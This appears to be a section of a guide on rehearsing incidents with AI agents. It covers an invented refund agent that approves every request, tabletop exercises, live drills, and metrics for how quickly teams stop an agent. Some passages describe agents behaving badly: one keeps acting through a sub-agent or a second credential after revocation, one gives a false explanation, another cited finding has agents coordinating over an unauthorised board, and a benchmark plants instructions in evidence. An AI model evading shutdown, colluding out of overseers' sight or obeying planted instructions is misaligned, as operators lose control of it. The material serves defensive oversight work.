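In the last invented case, a shop has 900 refund requests waiting. The manager tells the agent to "clear the backlog". She wants it to decide each request under the refund policy, but it approves all of them. The payment provider pays out approved refunds at six every evening.

| Time | Run sheet |
|---|---|
| Alert | The agent approves 20 requests in a row |
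| First minute | Hold this evening's payments and any emails to customers, then pause the agent |
| First ten minutes | The manager explains what she wanted |
| First hour | Check that the instruction and the policy were both in the context, then replay the run with clearer wording |
| First day | Decide all the approved requests again under the policy |
| Wrong diagnosis if | The agent also approves everything with the clearer wording |

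The shop normally approves 60% of requests. If each decision were independent, 20 approvals in a row would occur by chance about once in 27,000 sequences of 20, so the alert is fairly reliable. But requests often arrive in groups. After a recall of a faulty kettle, 20 valid requests in a row would be normal.

Holding the payments also stops refunds that the agent approved before the alert. Pausing only the agent would still let those refunds go out at six.

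Only the manager knows what she meant, and a leading question such as "You didn't mean approve everything, did you?" could push her toward saying no. A better question is what the agent should have done with a request outside the policy. If the agent still approves everything when the wording is clear, the policy may have been missing from its context, or customers may have written instructions into their requests.

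### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one. A moderator describes the alert, asks what each person would do, and then adds complications, called injects. Nobody touches a working system, so the exercise takes little more than the participants' time.

In-Q-Tel's exercise, Deepfake Incident Response, is about an AI failure without an attacker. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a run at the US National Defense University in September 2023. Participants spent over 90 minutes as an intelligence agency's incident response team, in seven roles including a data scientist, a lawyer and a deputy director. In the scenario, the agency's analysts had used a fictional program, FakeFinder, to judge whether a politically explosive video was genuine, and then a report claimed that the program was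 unreliable. In-Q-Tel based this on its own 2021 tests, in which one real detector was six times more likely to call a genuine video fake if the video showed an East Asian face rather than a White one.

The injects added an imminent invasion of Taiwan. The group decided to go ahead with the intelligence and was wrong. The officer who played the senior analyst wrote that she had tried to gain time and shift responsibility from her team to the data scientist's program. She also thought the group decided more slowly because its members didn't know each other, which is a good reason to rehearse with colleagues who would be on duty together.

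Brennan and colleagues report no response times. The exercise trains people to make decisions based on doubtful information, but it doesn't test containment, because FakeFinder only assesses videos and nobody had to stop it. Brennen says In-Q-Tel's tabletop exercises now take 60 minutes.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario closer to a runaway agent. The research organisation RAND ran it four times as a two-hour exercise for ten to 16 players, who acted as senior US security officials. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, and learned a week later in the game that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. They also wanted a plan, written before the crisis, for finding and shutting down compromised systems.

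Unlike a government, which has to know whom to blame because it may retaliate, a company doesn't need to settle the cause first. If its team spends the first ten minutes of a tabletop exercise arguing about the cause, it has found a fault in its playbook.

CISA has held two exercises on AI incidents. CISA says the first brought together more than 50 experts for four hours to work on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. The second tested a draft playbook for sharing information between companies and government, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Neither account includes measured results.

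NIST's exercises on the subject are still a proposal. MeriTalk reports that the agency may use them in a planned community for AI incident management.

A company can write its own exercise from a run sheet. The refund case might fill an hour like this, with the last ten minutes for review:

| Minute | Inject | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent has approved 20 requests in a row | Who may hold the payments |
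| 10 | The manager is on a plane | Who decides in her place |
| 20 | The agent blames a new refund policy | Whether anyone checks the claim |
| 35 | Approvals continue after the team revokes the agent's credential | Who looks for a sub-agent or a second credential |
| 45 | A customer publishes an email confirming a refund | Who answers, and whether the shop pays |

The false explanation at minute 20 comes from broadcasting. In TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live*, a trainee receives a confidently worded AI summary that attributes the fault to a clock failure, which the monitoring data don't support. The trainee has to find out which part of the signal path failed before restarting anything.

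Kovrr's *agent incident response containment is the easy part* suggests asking in the review which control stopped the agent, which record shows what it did, who classified the incident and how quickly, and what the team could reverse. Any unclear answer counts as a finding. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, with a different type of scenario each time. Saul wants the engineers and the business owners in the same room, since they know different consequences of a shutdown. SeaGL's *Learn practical skills TODAY to prepare for AI Incident Response* (2025) presents a free AI-themed extension of an incident response card game, which a team can use if it has nobody to write scenarios.

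Access tokens can work for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Kovrr, which sells risk management services, that stopping an agent is a solved problem. A tabletop exercise doesn't show how long revocation takes, because participants only say they would revoke the credential.

### Live drills in a copy of the system

In a live drill, the team lets an agent fail in a copy of the system and then has to stop it. To rehearse a context failure, the organiser removes or changes one piece of context. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists drills among the US agencies' ten practices.

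| Case | What the organiser changes |
|---|---|
| Mail agent | Deletes the rule about approvals from the summary after compaction |
| Infrastructure agent | Replaces the current register with last month's |
| Test agent | Points the configuration to a second copy labelled "live" |
| Refund agent | Replaces a clear instruction with "clear the backlog" |

The copy of the system used for the drill should contain invented customers, and its outgoing messages should go to a mailbox that only the team can read. Before the drill, the organiser confirms that the copy can't reach the live system, because otherwise the drill for the test agent could cause a real incident of the kind it rehearses.

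The organiser describes the change in a sealed note and gives it to an observer. The engineer on duty knows that a drill will take place that week, but not when or which agent will fail. After stopping the agent, she has to use the logs to identify the missing context, and the observer compares her answer with the note. Saul also recommends having analysts fetch the evidence during a simulated incident. He suggests preparing a card that lists, for each business function, the investigator's questions, the log that holds each answer and the search to run.

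Removing the instruction may not make the agent fail. A careful model might still ask before it sends a reply, leaving the engineer with nothing to stop. A team can therefore run two tests. In the first, it repeats the run without the instruction, perhaps 20 times, and counts how often the agent does harm. In the second, it times the responders while a script sends the harmful calls from one of those runs, so the failure is certain to happen.

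A drill should continue after the agent appears to have stopped. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent has lost its access and stopped all activity. According to the article, agents must be tested as a team. It cites METR's finding that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages through an unauthorised board before the attack on Hugging Face. If the mail agent has three sub-agents, the drill has to include all of them.

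Smaller drills can test one task at a time. *Incident response drills*, by the former US government software team 18F, has staff publish a fake key in a code repository, practise replacing it in a development system, and remove it from the repository's history. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests picking a service account at random and timing how long staff take to find out what the account can reach and what it has done in the last 90 days. SANS also asks when the company last replaced all its credentials "for real rather than on paper". These exercises take less preparation than a full drill, but they leave out the time people need to make decisions.

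### What to measure

The observer should take the times from system logs, because people under pressure are poor judges of how long something took.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the first harmful action until an alert reaches a person or program that can stop the agent |
| Time to stop | From the first harmful action until the last one that takes effect |
| Harmful actions after the stop order | Those that take effect after someone, or a program, has ordered the stop |
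| Share of damage reversed | Harmful changes that the team has fully undone by a fixed deadline, divided by all harmful changes |
| False stops | Harmless runs that someone or something stopped, divided by all harmless runs |

To measure false stops, a drill must include harmless runs, and the engineer must not know which ones they are. Otherwise, a team could get excellent times by stopping every agent at the first alert.

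If a control blocks the agent before it does any harm, the team can't measure a time to stop because there is no first harmful action to measure from. The team should count these runs separately as prevented, because simply leaving them out of the average would leave its best results unreported.

Teams also have to agree beforehand on what counts as success. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* notes that one team may be satisfied with an alert while another expects containment. The article, by an executive of the security-testing company AttackIQ, recommends recording how long decisions took, whether containment worked and how it affected the service.

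### A worked drill

Suppose the letting agency rehearses the mail agent's failure. The agent writes 24 unapproved replies a minute, but the mail server sends only 20, so a queue builds up.

| Minute | Event | Replies sent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first unapproved reply goes out | 1 |
| 2 | An alert reaches the engineer on duty | 40 |
| 9 | She orders the stop | 180 |
| 10 | The agent loses access, with 40 replies in the queue | 200 |
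| 12 | The last queued reply goes out | 240 |

The time to detection is 2 minutes and the time to stop is 12. After the stop order, 60 more replies go out, 40 of them after the agent has lost its access.

The table shows how many replies would have gone out if the agency had changed one or more of the delays.

| Change | Replies sent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 0 |
| The alert arrives after 1 minute | 216 | 24 |
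| The agent loses access as soon as she orders the stop | 216 | 24 |
| Outgoing mail freezes when she orders the stop | 180 | 60 |
| She decides in 1 minute instead of 7 | 96 | 144 |
| She decides in 1 minute and outgoing mail freezes | 60 | 180 |

The agency should first cut the seven minutes spent deciding. The engineer spent them trying to phone the office manager, because she couldn't tell from the run sheet that she was allowed to stop the agent without permission. Adding a sentence to make this clear costs nothing, whereas a faster alert might require new software and would prevent far fewer replies.

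Freezing outgoing mail comes next. It stops 60 replies if the engineer takes seven minutes to decide, but only another 36 if she takes one minute, because fewer replies pile up in the queue. The value of each improvement depends on the others, so the agency should repeat the drill after every change. FedScoop also advises this, because a completed repair ticket doesn't prove that the defence has improved. A mail server that refuses unapproved replies would be better than any of these changes, since it would have reduced the number sent to zero.

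The agent also moved 800 letters out of the inbox during the drill. The team put 780 of them back by the end of the day but couldn't recall any of the 240 replies. A combined figure of 75% of damage reversed (780 of 1,040) would hide that the team reversed none of the more serious harm, so the agency should report a separate share for each type of action.

The organiser had mixed in 20 harmless runs, and the engineer stopped two of them. That is a false stop rate of 10%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. The next drill should check whether a one-minute decision leads to more false stops. If it does, the agency may still accept them, because restarting a mail agent takes a few minutes, while a wrong promise to a tenant could cost a month's rent.

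### Measured results

No published drill or exercise appears to have measured how quickly people stop an agent that is acting on incomplete context. The nearest measurements come from experiments in which software responded instead of people.

*OpenSec* (2026) tested AI models as incident responders in simulated attacks, where some of the evidence contained planted instructions. GPT-5.2 was the fastest to take a containment step, at step 4.1 on average, after investigating only 27% of the episode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until step 10.6, or 70% of the episode, and had the lowest false positive rate, which was still 45%. The models generally acted against the right target but also against wrong ones. The results cover 2025 models facing attackers, and steps don't translate into minutes, but they support measuring false positives together with speed.

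The times that Xiao and colleagues report for AIR, which are in seconds, are not a suitable target for a human team either. They cover single steps, whereas the usual security metrics cover whole incidents and often run to days or months, so Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly. Until someone publishes results from live drills, a company can best judge its results by comparing them with those from its previous drill.
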